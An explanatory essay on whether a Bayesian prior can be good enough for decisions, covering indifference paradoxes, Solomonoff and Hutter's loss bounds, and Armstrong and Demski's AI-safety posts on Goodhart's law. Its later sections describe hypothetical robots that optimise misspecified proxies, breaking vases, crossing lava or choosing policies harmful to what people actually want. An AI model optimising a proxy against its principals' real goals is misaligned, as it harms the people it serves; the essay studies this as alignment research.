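# Whether a prior can be good enough for decisions when no prior is objectively correct

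## What a prior is and what "good enough" could mean

Bayesian decision theory describes how to choose when the consequences are uncertain. A decision-maker gives each hypothesis a probability, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the option with the highest expected value. The prior is the set of probabilities held before considering the evidence at hand, and Bayes' rule determines how to revise it into the posterior, the probabilities held afterward. The rule does not determine which prior to start with, and philosophers and statisticians have disagreed for more than a century about whether any prior is the correct one.

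If no prior is objectively correct, a decision-maker may still hope for one that is good enough, meaning that its faults do little harm to the decisions based on it. The usual advice is to choose a broad prior, which spreads probability over many hypotheses and rules out few, so that the true one gets a fair share. Whether this advice is sound depends a good deal on what "good enough" means and on whether the hypotheses are about facts or about what somebody wants.

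### A small decision

A gardener has a packet of old seeds and must either sow them or buy fresh ones. She considers two hypotheses. Either the packet is sound and each seed has an 80% chance of germinating, or it is stale and each has a 20% chance. These are her hypothesis class, the set of all hypotheses she gives some probability. She also needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. In hers, sowing sound seeds scores 1, sowing stale seeds scores 0, and buying scores 0.7 in either case, because fresh seed fills the bed but costs money.

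With a prior of 0.5 on each hypothesis, sowing the old seeds has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and she should buy. Suppose, though, that she first puts one seed on damp paper and it sprouts. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

P(sound | sprout) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

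After the sprout, sowing has an expected utility of 0.8 and beats buying. A neighbour with the same utility function distrusts old packets and starts from a prior of 0.3. After seeing the same sprout, the neighbour updates to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, and buys instead.

The loss from a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best one available. The neighbour loses 0.3 if the packet is sound, and the gardener loses 0.7 if it is stale. Neither of them needs an exact prior to choose well. After one sprout, sowing is better if the posterior is above 0.7, which corresponds to a prior above about 0.37, and buying is better if it is below. Priors of 0.4 and 0.9 are therefore equally good for this decision, since both lead to sowing. Much of the appeal of a good-enough prior is that many different priors lead to the same choice.

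### Why there may be no correct prior

Perhaps the gardener or the neighbour started with the wrong prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this question "the problem of the priors" and illustrates it with ravens. The probability axioms and Bayes' rule don't determine whether seeing a hundred black ravens should make someone more confident that the next will be black, because confidence rises under some coherent priors and falls under others. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias. The simplest version of this requirement is the principle of indifference, which says to spread probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

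The principle works well for a die, but for a continuous quantity it can give conflicting answers, a problem the mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised in 1889. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates it with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory produces cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and we want the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot. An even spread over side lengths gives 1/2. But a cube with a side under half a foot is also a cube with a face area under 1/4 square foot and a volume under 1/8 cubic foot, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4, and an even spread over volumes gives 1/8. In general, an even spread over the k-th power of the side gives (1/2)^k, so we can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing k.

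Nothing in the description of the factory favours length over volume. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, attributes the problem to the word "similar". The principle assigns equal probabilities to propositions that are similar in a certain respect, and it is hard to explain which respect counts. The problem also arises when there are only finitely many possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, imagine drawing 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white ones. Someone who gives equal probability to each possible number of black balls drawn gives "none" a probability of about one in a thousand. But someone who gives equal probability to each possible sequence puts nearly all the weight on totals close to 500, because roughly 10^300 sequences contain exactly 500 black balls and only one contains none.

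Objective Bayesians have replies. The philosopher Roger White points out that the principle of indifference requires a judgement that the evidence is symmetric between the possibilities. He argues that the judgements behind Bertrand's cases already contradict one another, so at least one of them must be mistaken. The principle itself may then not be at fault, but this leaves open which judgement to drop. The physicist Edwin Jaynes offered a more constructive answer, the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit one's background knowledge. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. Over finitely many outcomes, with no further knowledge, the principle assigns each outcome the same probability, as indifference does. For continuous quantities the result still depends on the choice of variable, so Jaynes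 added an invariance condition, which requires equivalent formulations of a problem to receive the same probabilities.

Harold Jeffreys had already found a rule with this property. Jeffreys's prior for a parameter θ is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how sharply data distinguish neighbouring values of θ. Restating the problem in terms of another parameter φ leaves the probability of every range of values unchanged, because √I(φ) dφ = √I(θ) dθ. Suppose a square has a side s between 1 and 4 centimetres. Indifference gives the range from 1 to 2 a probability of 1/3 if applied to lengths and 3/15 if applied to areas. The invariant approach gives s a density proportional to 1/s, so the probability is ln 2 / ln 4 = 1/2. Working with areas gives ln 4 / ln 16, which is also 1/2. The cube factory is harder because the cubes' sides can be arbitrarily small. The integral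 of 1/s from 0 to 1 is infinite, so this approach gives no probability unless someone specifies a smallest size.

Whether symmetry can determine a prior in general is disputed. In Bertrand's best-known puzzle, one draws a random chord of a circle and has to find the probability that it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Fixing one end and picking a random angle gives 1/3, picking the chord's midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and picking the midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. Jaynes argued that the answer must not change when one rotates, rescales or shifts the circle. He derived 1/2 from this, and found agreement in an experiment with straws thrown at a circle on the floor. But Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three answers from the same symmetries. The mathematical meaning of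 shifting the circle depends on how one imagines the chord being selected, so one still needs the missing information about the selection procedure to get a single answer.

Many who use such rules claim less for them than the word "objective" suggests. Over time, Jeffreys moved from treating these priors as the unique representation of ignorance towards treating them as conventions. José Bernardo's *Reference Analysis* proposes its priors as consensus standards for scientific communication and denies that they describe anyone's beliefs. Kass and Wasserman's *The selection of prior distributions by formal rules* (1996) finds Jeffreys's rules reasonable when data are plentiful, but considers it dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns, which is when the prior matters most.

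Rathmanner and Hutter are bolder, defending a universal prior that they call "completely objective". It gives each computable hypothesis a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it, but that length depends on the machine that runs the program. They concede that attempts to single out the most natural machine are circular, and argue that the choice among intuitively natural machines makes little practical difference. That may well be right for long-run prediction, but it doesn't show that there is one correct prior. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology, several prominent objective Bayesians, including Jaynes, are not committed to there being one.

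### The argument for a broad prior

Many older arguments resemble the argument that a prior need only be good enough, but the form discussed here comes from a 2019 exchange between two AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski, about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises it hard. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) proposed giving an AI a best guess at what people want and a description of how uncertain that guess is, hoping that the AI would avoid plans that are good only if the guess is exactly right. Demski replied two months later with *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Demski had earlier claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least one form of the law, the predictable disappointment that comes from picking whichever option has the highest estimate, but withdrew that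 claim in this post.

Demski notes that someone in Armstrong's position could argue in their defence that once we have put our uncertainty into a probability distribution over possible utility functions, we can do no better than maximise expected value. Demski accepts this in two cases. The first is when the distribution is objectively right, so that the true utility function is drawn from it. Demski thinks this is unrealistic, because whoever holds the distribution is a small part of a world far more complicated than any distribution they could write down. The second is when the distribution expresses one's own uncertainty exactly. No actual implementation will do that either, even if people have exact degrees of belief. We can then only hope for a prior that is "good enough".

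An obvious way for a prior to fail is to be overconfident in a wrong conclusion, and the obvious remedy is to make it broad. Demski gives reasoning that would justify this remedy. An explicit prior can be worse than our real uncertainty only to the extent that it gives too little weight to the correct option, so a prior that gives reasonable weight to every possibility we take seriously should be good enough.

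Demski sets out this reasoning to question it. Even if there is a true utility function, Demski doubts that a modest weight protects it, since on a first analysis a weight below one half may not guarantee it any consideration. There may also be no true utility function to give weight to. The reasoning is still attractive, and for prediction, theorems support it by bounding the total error in terms of the weight on the truth. It is also very simple, because only the weight w on the correct hypothesis matters, not how the remaining 1 − w is divided among the wrong ones.

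### Good enough compared with what?

As stated, the argument uses two different standards. It compares the explicit prior with "our true uncertainty", but measures the shortfall by the weight on "the correct option". A prior can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

The most demanding test compares a decision-maker with someone who knows the truth, so it makes sense only if there is a truth to know. If the packet was sound, the neighbour's prior of 0.3 fell short by this test, because it led to a loss of 0.3 that an informed person would have avoided. The total of such losses over many decisions is called regret, and a prior is good enough if it keeps regret small.

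One can instead ask whether a prior leads to choices close to those one would make using one's considered probabilities. Suppose the gardener relies on a computer program into which she has hastily typed 0.3, although on reflection she would say 0.5. After the sprout, the program recommends buying. Starting from 0.5, however, sowing is worth 0.8 and buying 0.7, so she loses 0.1 in expectation by using the hasty figure, whatever the packet turns out to contain. *AISC team report* (2023), by a research team at AI Safety Camp, describes a related but stricter ideal, a distribution that captures all the available information about an agent's goals. An agent that acts on such a distribution may still get a bad outcome, but it could not have chosen better given what it knew. The team doubts that any agent could have such a distribution in practice, because priors are hard to specify and the exact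 computation may be infeasible. The team adds that the actions that look best are usually unlike the cases on which the designers have much data, and an agent has to rely most on its prior where data are scarce.

A more modest standard is to do as well as the best hypothesis in the class. Suppose the seeds germinate at a rate of 55%, so that neither of the gardener's hypotheses is true. Each sprout favours "sound" by as much as each failure favours "stale", and slightly more than half of the seeds will sprout. If she keeps testing, she will therefore approach certainty that the packet is sound, which is the nearer hypothesis, and she will sow. If the score for sowing rises in a straight line from 0 at a 20% rate to 1 at 80%, sowing is worth about 0.58, which is about 0.12 less than buying. She has still done as well as the best hypothesis available to her, although she is confident in a false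 one.

Evidence may not bring people with different priors to the same conclusion, even if they seek only the best approximation that a wrong model allows. Statisticians call the parameter value at which a wrong model comes closest to reality the pseudo-true value. Within the class of priors studied in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2024), the posterior concentrates around this value under priors that treat the model's error as negligible, but seemingly small changes to the prior make the concentration fail dramatically. The paper finds the assumption of negligible error implausible in many economic applications. Where concentration fails, researchers who disagree about the form and size of the error end up with different posteriors and different decision rules.

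### Facts and values

The gardener's hypotheses were about facts. Suppose now that she knows everything relevant about seeds and soil but is planting for an absent friend, and does not know whether the friend wants flowers or vegetables. Her hypotheses are then utility functions, which she can weight as before. If she is unsure about both facts and values, she maximises expected utility over both together. The arithmetic is the same, but two other things change.

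One difference is how evidence bears on each. A hypothesis about germination gives a probability to each possible result on the damp paper, so the result counts for or against it. A utility function by itself predicts nothing, so what the friend planted last year is evidence of what the friend wants only given some assumption about how wants lead to planting. The friend may have been short of time or have taken whatever the shop had in stock. Two people can therefore agree about everything the friend ever did and still disagree about what the friend wants, because they make different assumptions about how wants lead to behaviour.

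The other is how the mixture, the weighted average of all the hypotheses, is used. When the hypotheses are about facts, the gardener uses the mixture as a forecast to pursue a fixed goal, and what comes up in the bed can show that the forecast was poor. When they are about values, the mixture is the goal. She plants whatever scores highest on the weighted average of the candidate utility functions, and she cannot learn from a full harvest whether it was the right thing to grow.

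This affects some of the standards more than others. We can still ask whether her weights on flowers and vegetables match her considered uncertainty about the friend. But we can compare her with someone who knows the truth only if there is a fact about what the friend wants, precise enough to score every possible garden. Comparing her with the best hypothesis in the class requires something similar, because one utility function can be closer than another only if there is a target to measure from.

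## The view that a small weight on the truth is enough

The theorems that favour a broad prior come from sequence prediction, in which a forecaster sees a long series of outcomes one at a time and assigns probabilities to the possibilities before each one. The theorems limit how much a poor prior can worsen these forecasts. The limit depends on w, the weight the prior puts on the truth, which can be very small.

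### Why the mixture cannot fall far behind

Write μ(x) for the probability that the true hypothesis gives to a whole series of outcomes x, and ξ(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to it. The mixture is a weighted average, so ξ(x) equals w × μ(x) plus a similar product for each wrong hypothesis. None of those products is negative, and leaving them out can only make the total smaller. Therefore

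ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

for every series, whatever its length. Mathematicians call this multiplicative dominance. The argument throws away everything the wrong hypotheses contribute, which is why only w matters.

The next step needs a way to score forecasts. If a forecaster gave probability p to the outcome that then occurred, the log-loss is −ln p, which is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of the whole series, so adding up the log-losses gives minus the logarithm of that probability. Taking −ln of both sides of the inequality yields

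−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w)

The left side is the mixture's total log-loss, and −ln μ(x) is the total for someone who knows the truth. The gap between them is at most ln(1/w), no matter how many outcomes there are, so the expected gap, written D, has the same limit. Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory in the 1960s, published a version of this bound for binary series in 1978.

Suppose the gardener starts with 0.5 on "sound", the packet is sound, and three seeds in a row sprout. Her forecasts of a sprout were 0.5, 0.68 and 0.76, which multiply to 0.26. Someone who knew the packet was sound would have said 0.8 each time, which multiplies to 0.512. She is behind by ln(0.512/0.26), or about 0.68. This is just under the bound of ln 2, or about 0.69, which she can't exceed however many more seeds she tests.

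Because the total is limited, the individual forecasts must also improve. If the truth has a weight of 1/1,000, the mixture's probability for an outcome is expected to differ from the true probability by more than 0.1 on at most about 690 occasions, even if the series never ends.

If the true hypothesis is deterministic, we can bound the number of mistakes made by a forecaster who always bets on the outcome the mixture makes most probable. A wrong bet means that the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves ξ(x). Since ξ(x) can never fall below w, the forecaster can make at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. That means at most 9 for a weight of 1/1,000 and 19 for a weight of one in a million.

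### From forecasts to decisions

Forecasts matter here because people act on them. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives the example of someone choosing each morning between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella brings a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while sunglasses bring a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 1/8. A forecast of 90% when the true chance is 30% does no harm, since both lead to the umbrella. A wrong forecast increases the expected loss only when the forecast and the true chance lie on opposite sides of 1/8, and the increase is at most 0.8 times the error in the forecast.

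Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2003) turns this into a theorem for any table of losses between 0 and 1. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who knows the true hypothesis and always chooses best. Someone who relies on the mixture loses at most

D + √(4LD + D²)

more than that, where D is at most ln(1/w). An earlier bound by Merhav and Feder was √(2nD), where n is the number of decisions. Hutter's is tighter in a long run if the informed person loses less than 1/2 per decision on average. Over 100,000 decisions with an average loss of 0.1, for instance, L is 10,000. With a weight of 1/1,000 on the truth, Merhav and Feder's formula allows an extra loss of about 1,175 and Hutter's about 533.

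The table gives the most that Hutter's theorem allows for several weights and several values of L, with the extra loss as a percentage of L in brackets.

| Weight on the truth | L = 100 | L = 10,000 | L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 60 (60%) | 533 (5.3%) | 5,263 (0.5%) |
| 1/1,000,000 | 89 (89%) | 757 (7.6%) | 7,448 (0.7%) |
| 2^−1000, about 10^−301 | 1,564 (1,564%) | 6,004 (60%) | 53,353 (5.3%) |

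At L = 10,000, cutting the weight from a thousandth to a millionth raises the extra loss from 5.3% to 7.6%. The increase is small because D depends on the logarithm of the weight, so the cut only doubles D, from 6.9 to 13.8. When L is much larger than D, the extra loss is roughly 2√(LD), so doubling D multiplies the extra loss by only about 1.4.

The logarithm reflects how quickly evidence accumulates. Each sprout multiplies the gardener's odds on "sound" by four, and each failure divides them by four. If she had started with a weight of 1/1,000 on "sound", she would need five more sprouts than failures to reach even odds. If she had started with one in a million, she would need ten more sprouts than failures. A sound packet supplies that surplus after about 8 seeds in the first case and 17 in the second, so making the starting weight a thousand times smaller adds about eight seeds to the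 test.

Reducing the weight on the truth can matter more when knowing the truth gives only a small advantage. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) describes a dealer with two dice, one with two black faces and four white, the other with four black and two white. The dealer uses a hidden rule to choose which die to roll. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. A player who knows the rule gains 33 cents a round on average. One who gives the rule a weight of w can expect an overall profit after at most 330 × ln(1/w) rounds, which is about 2,280 rounds for a weight of a thousandth and 4,560 for a millionth. Cutting the weight from a thousandth to a millionth doubles this limit, and a player with limited funds might run out of money before reaching it.

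### What the theorem assumes

The true hypothesis must be in the class, so that w is above zero. If it is missing, the guarantee holds only in special cases, such as when the class contains a hypothesis close enough to the truth. The decision-maker's actions must also have no effect on what happens next. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but many important decisions change the situations that follow them, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those decisions.

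Losses must be bounded too. Any bounded losses can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but one unit is then the worst possible loss in a single decision. For umbrellas, that is a soaking. For a weight of 1/1,000, the smallest allowance the theorem makes is 2D, or about 14 units, when L is zero. That is hard to call a small loss if each unit is as bad as a death.

The theorem also assumes that the table of losses is known, so it supports a broad prior over facts. Someone unsure which table of losses is right would need a further argument.

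### The price of breadth

The bound improves as w grows, but we can't give every hypothesis a large weight because the weights must sum to one. At most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and with equal weights, doubling the number of hypotheses halves the weight of each. If the true hypothesis is deterministic, each doubling raises the number of mistakes the bound allows by one.

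No method can guarantee fewer than 20 mistakes on every binary series of length 20. There are about a million such series, and whatever a forecaster predicts at each step, one of them has the opposite outcome every time. The mixture with equal weights guarantees no more than 20 mistakes, so no other method can offer a better guarantee. The defender of breadth can fairly answer that 20 mistakes are few for a method that considers a million possibilities.

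For a given class of hypotheses, changing the weights can reduce the mixture's loss under some hypotheses only by increasing it under others. Hutter proves that no forecaster can do at least as well as the mixture under every hypothesis and better under some. If a rival method's loss exceeds the mixture's by Δ under just one hypothesis, its loss under another can be lower than the mixture's by at most Δ times the ratio of the first hypothesis's weight to the second's. A forecaster who knows something about the source should therefore use that knowledge to exclude hypotheses, which increases the weight of those that remain.

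When the hypotheses form a continuum, each has a weight of zero, so the argument needs a small repair. The gardener might spread her prior evenly over every germination rate between 0 and 1. After n seeds the data can't distinguish rates closer together than about 1/√n, so the argument can use the weight on a small range around the true rate. This range shrinks as n grows, so D grows with the logarithm of n instead of staying below a fixed limit. If the true rate is 55%, D is at most about 4.4 after 10,000 seeds, whereas with her original prior, which allowed only 80% and 20%, her expected log-loss would exceed that of someone who knew the rate by nearly 1,600.

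### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff took breadth about as far as computation allows. His universal forecast uses a universal computer, one that can run any program, and a coin toss chooses each bit of the program it runs. The forecast for a given series is the probability that the computer's output begins with that series. A program of k bits turns up with probability 2^−k, so short programs contribute most. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains that this forecast equals, up to a constant factor, the mixture under the universal prior already described, in which a hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of 2^−K.

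With these weights, ln(1/w) is K × ln 2, so the total penalty for not knowing the truth is proportional to the truth's complexity. A hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to write down has the weight in the last row of the table, which still keeps the extra loss to about 5% when L is around a million. The weights are also hard to improve on, because any other set that a short program can compute lowers ln(1/w) by at most a constant for any hypothesis.

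The bound can overstate how many errors to expect. Hutter's example is a series that repeats one detailed picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is then on the order of a million, which is useless. But after the picture has appeared once, the rest of the series can be described briefly as repeats of it, and a second bound shows that few errors remain. So a tiny initial weight on the truth need not lead to a long run of errors if the early evidence contains most of what there is to learn.

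Nobody can compute the universal forecast exactly, because no procedure can determine in general which programs will ever produce an output. Practical versions use a narrower class of models. Rathmanner and Hutter describe one version, context tree weighting, which mixes all tree-shaped models of a certain kind up to a chosen depth. The number of these models grows doubly exponentially with the depth, but the method still computes the whole mixture efficiently. A prior can therefore be very broad and still practical, although the guarantee then covers only cases where the truth is one of these models.

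### How much the choice of machine matters

The standard reply to the objection that K depends on the machine is the invariance theorem, which *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) states for any two universal machines. To run one machine's programs on the other, we put a fixed-length translator in front of them, so switching machines changes every K by at most some constant C. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes, adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a constant. Switching machines therefore changes no weight by more than a factor of 2^C.

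If C is 100 bits, a weight can change by a factor of about 10^30. In Hutter's theorem that adds at most 69 to D, which is small over a long enough run. But C has no upper limit that holds for all pairs of machines. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to alter a machine so that a very short program runs a long one, which makes any chosen series count as simple. Hutter's 2007 paper treats a constant of 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even one of 2^30, about a billion. An extra billion bits would add some 740 million to D, and L would have to be about a trillion for the theorem to keep the extra loss near 5%.

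When the data sequence is short, the choice of machine can determine the forecast. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a natural machine, for which an unbroken run of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine for which the reverse is true. Someone who has seen only zeros has no reason within the theory to prefer the natural machine's forecast. The two forecasts eventually agree, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide before they do.

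Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for a short series, one can get any prediction by choosing a suitable machine. They propose putting everything already known, ideally the whole of science, before the new data, so that the series is never short. This should work well when the translators between the machines in dispute are much shorter than that record. It can't work for all machines, since someone can always design one with a longer translator, so the proposal still needs a way to rule out the strange ones. One could require a short translator to some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Most people would probably agree that the gruesome machine is unnatural, but that judgement comes from outside the theory.

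### How good the best prior can be

All these bounds compare the mixture with a forecaster who knows the truth. When the class is so large that no forecaster can learn to predict well under every hypothesis in it, it is fairer to compare the mixture with the best forecaster of any kind. Some method that doesn't start from a prior might do much better than every Bayesian.

*Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) shows that for any class of hypotheses, however large, and any forecasting method, some prior over the class predicts almost as well as the method, as long as the truth is in the class. After every number of outcomes n, and whichever hypothesis in the class is true, the total expected log-loss of the prior's mixture exceeds the method's by at most 8 log n plus a much smaller term. With logarithms to base 2, the main term is about 160 bits after a million outcomes,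 or less than a thousandth of a bit per outcome. Ryabko's earlier work had shown only that the best prior does as well in the limit, which left open the possibility that it does badly over any practical length of time.

The gap can't always be reduced to a constant. Ryabko considers the class of binary series that contain only zeros from some point on, and compares each Bayesian with a forecaster who always says 50% and therefore loses exactly one bit per outcome. A prior has to divide its weight among series according to where their last 1 falls. As the last 1 comes later, less weight is left over, and the number of series that must share it doubles with each step. Some of these series therefore receive less probability than the 50% forecasts would give them, by a factor that grows without limit. The Bayesian's total loss on any single series is finite, while the other forecaster's is infinite.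 But at infinitely many times there is some series on which the Bayesian has lost more so far, and by ever larger amounts.

These results show that a good enough prior exists for prediction, but not that any broad prior will do. Ryabko cites work by David Freedman and Persi Diaconis in which some priors, and in a certain sense most, never lead to the truth, however much data arrives. The proof also doesn't give a forecaster a way to choose a prior. It builds the prior from the forecasting method that the prior is meant to match, so the forecaster would already need a good method to use it. Ryabko says the most important open problem is to find a general way of constructing such priors.

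## The view that uncertainty about values is enough if nothing known is left out

The theorems about prediction can't help someone who is unsure what to aim for. Armstrong argues instead that maximising expected utility works well as long as the prior over values contains everything we know about what people want, including what we know about the gaps in our own descriptions of it. When a maximiser seems bound to do harm, Armstrong suspects that we have left relevant knowledge out of the prior.

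### Instructions as information

We know that our instructions are incomplete. Armstrong imagines a robot that has to cross a room to reach a flag and loses points for every turn it takes. Its designers notice that the shortest route runs over a baby, so they add a penalty for that. The robot then avoids the baby but runs over some vases, which the designers also valued but hadn't mentioned. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the penalty as one example of the kind of thing people value. From a few labelled objects, it might estimate that people care about one object in six, at a tenth of the baby's value, and choose a route that hits few objects of any kind.

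That estimate may be too low, because people are better at recognising a loss afterwards than at listing in advance everything they would mind losing. Suppose one object in three matters, but the designers first guess one in twelve, then raise their guess to one in nine and one in six as things get broken. A robot that has learned how far such guesses fall short can go straight to one in three. Armstrong concedes that people may also be uncertain in ways nobody has yet imagined, and that the robot's model might be unable to represent them.

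*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalizes a similar idea. It treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the one she intended, assuming she is more likely to write a function if following it would earn a high true reward in the environments she had in mind. In the paper's example, she is thinking of grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The robot would have behaved the same way on grass and dirt whatever value she put on lava, so the function she wrote is no evidence about that value, and the robot should stay uncertain about it.

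This uncertainty doesn't by itself keep the robot off the lava. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its expected value is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward drives across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of reward functions, and in simple versions of the problem it reliably avoided the lava. But such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

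### A thousand things people might care about

Armstrong thinks expected utility can produce this kind of caution without a separate worst-case rule. The model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) has 1,005 variables, all starting at zero. The agent knows that people care about 5 of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100, so each of the 1,000 has a 10% chance of mattering. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and investing x in a variable raises that variable to √x.

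If the objective is the average of the 5 known variables, the agent invests nothing in the candidates and 200 in each known variable, which raises each to about 14. Armstrong then changes the objective to the average of all 105 variables that matter. The agent can't compute this average, but it can maximise its expected value, in which a candidate counts a tenth as much as a known variable. With square-root returns, the best investment in a variable is proportional to the square of its weight, so the agent invests about 67 in each known variable and about 0.67 in each candidate.

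The last objective is the expected minimum of the 105. Armstrong uses it to express the idea that value is fragile, popularized by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A future could lose almost all its worth by lacking one thing that matters, however much it has of everything else. Since any candidate might be the one that falls short, the agent now invests equally in all 1,005.

| Objective | Value of each known variable | Value of each candidate | Expected average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
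|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known variables only | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Armstrong then makes some of the candidates "stiff", or harder to raise. According to the post, raising a stiff variable to a given value takes 40 times the usual investment, but its results fit a harsher rule, under which an investment raises a stiff variable to only a fortieth of the usual value. Matching an ordinary variable then takes 40², or 1,600, times the investment. An agent maximising the expected average leaves the stiff variables barely above zero. One maximising the expected minimum neglects them if there are few, since possibly none of them matters. The chance of that is about 35% with 10 stiff variables, but with 40 it is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level.

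To see why the change comes at about 40, suppose all the variables are level and the agent considers lowering the 40 stiff ones slightly. The resources freed would raise the other 965 by about 66 times as much. But the odds that at least one stiff variable matters are about 67 to 1, so the exchange is narrowly not worth making. (If raising a stiff variable took only 40 times the resources, the agent would keep even a single one level with the rest.) This caution greatly lowers the common level, which is about 0.12 with 40 stiff variables and almost 1 with none.

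### How much the shape of the utility contributes

The prior is equally broad for the last two objectives, so the difference between them comes entirely from how the variables combine. Diminishing returns matter too. If value rose in proportion to investment, a unit spent on a known variable would always add ten times as much to the expected average as a unit spent on a candidate. The agent would put its whole budget into the 5 known variables, even though it is certain that 100 of the candidates matter. Square-root returns prevent this because the first small investment in a variable is extremely productive, so even low-weight candidates get some of the budget.

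The minimum also doesn't protect a variable that matters under only a few hypotheses. With one stiff variable, the hypotheses under which it matters have a total weight of 10%. Under the harsher rule, the agent leaves that variable at about 0.07 and raises everything else to 0.99. With 40 stiff variables, the hypotheses under which at least one of them matters have 98.5% of the weight. The agent becomes cautious because caution is better under nearly all its hypotheses, and because value is already a minimum under every one of them.

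### When neglecting a hypothesis is right

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong asks whether it is a mistake to neglect the less likely hypothesis. A robot stands between two squares. On one hypothesis it earns one point for each turn on the left square, and on the other it earns one point for each turn on the right. If "left" has a weight of 50.1%, the robot should go left and stay there forever, although "right" is almost as likely. Even someone who wants the robot on the right should approve a policy of following the more probable hypothesis, if she has to decide before learning which hypothesis that will be and the two have an equal chance. The policy gives her half a point per turn on average. Dividing the time equally would give her no more and would waste turns on crossing between the squares.

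Armstrong argues that we fear such outcomes because we know things about our values that this example omits. The true utility function is probably complicated, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses will tend to give it little weight. It may also be hard to satisfy. Giving people flourishing lives is harder than raising some measure of flourishing, and an agent will put its effort into hypotheses that are easy to satisfy and not too unlikely. Armstrong proposes to address this second problem by rescaling the utility functions to make them comparable, though every standard method introduces small distortions.

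We also know that our values have diminishing returns. Twice as much friendship with no fun is not as good as having both. Armstrong supposes that after n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(ln n + 1) instead of 1, and finds that the robot will then visit both squares infinitely often, however little weight one of them has. But the first visit can take a very long time to come. Even with no penalty for crossing, if the hypothesis favoring one square has a weight of 10%, the robot first visits that square only after about 3,000 turns on the other. If the weight is 1%, the first visit comes after more than 10^42 turns.

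How quickly returns diminish therefore matters a great deal, and one commenter doubted that an agent could infer this rate. If the agent averages over several possible rates, the hypotheses with the slowest decline will probably dominate because they offer the largest totals. Armstrong again suggests rescaling.

How far the hypotheses conflict also matters. If we add a square worth 0.7 on the "left" hypothesis and 0.5 on the "right" one, the robot should go there, because it can expect 0.6 per turn instead of 0.501. But it should also go to a square worth 1.5 on "left" and −0.1 on "right", which is worse for anyone who wants "right" than the robot doing nothing.

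### What must not be left out

Knowing only that proxies tend to fail is still useful to an agent. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong writes the true utility as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is its error. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and the agent simply maximises V. But if V counts straight pieces of metal and U counts nails, the opposite error would make the true utility twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. Once the agent conditions on our belief that maximising V would be worse than some default policy, the expected error is no longer zero and counts against maximising V.

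A commenter objected that this counts only against that one policy and others known to have related errors, so the agent may choose a different policy that scores almost as well on V and is just as harmful. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information can't do much, and planned to add more.

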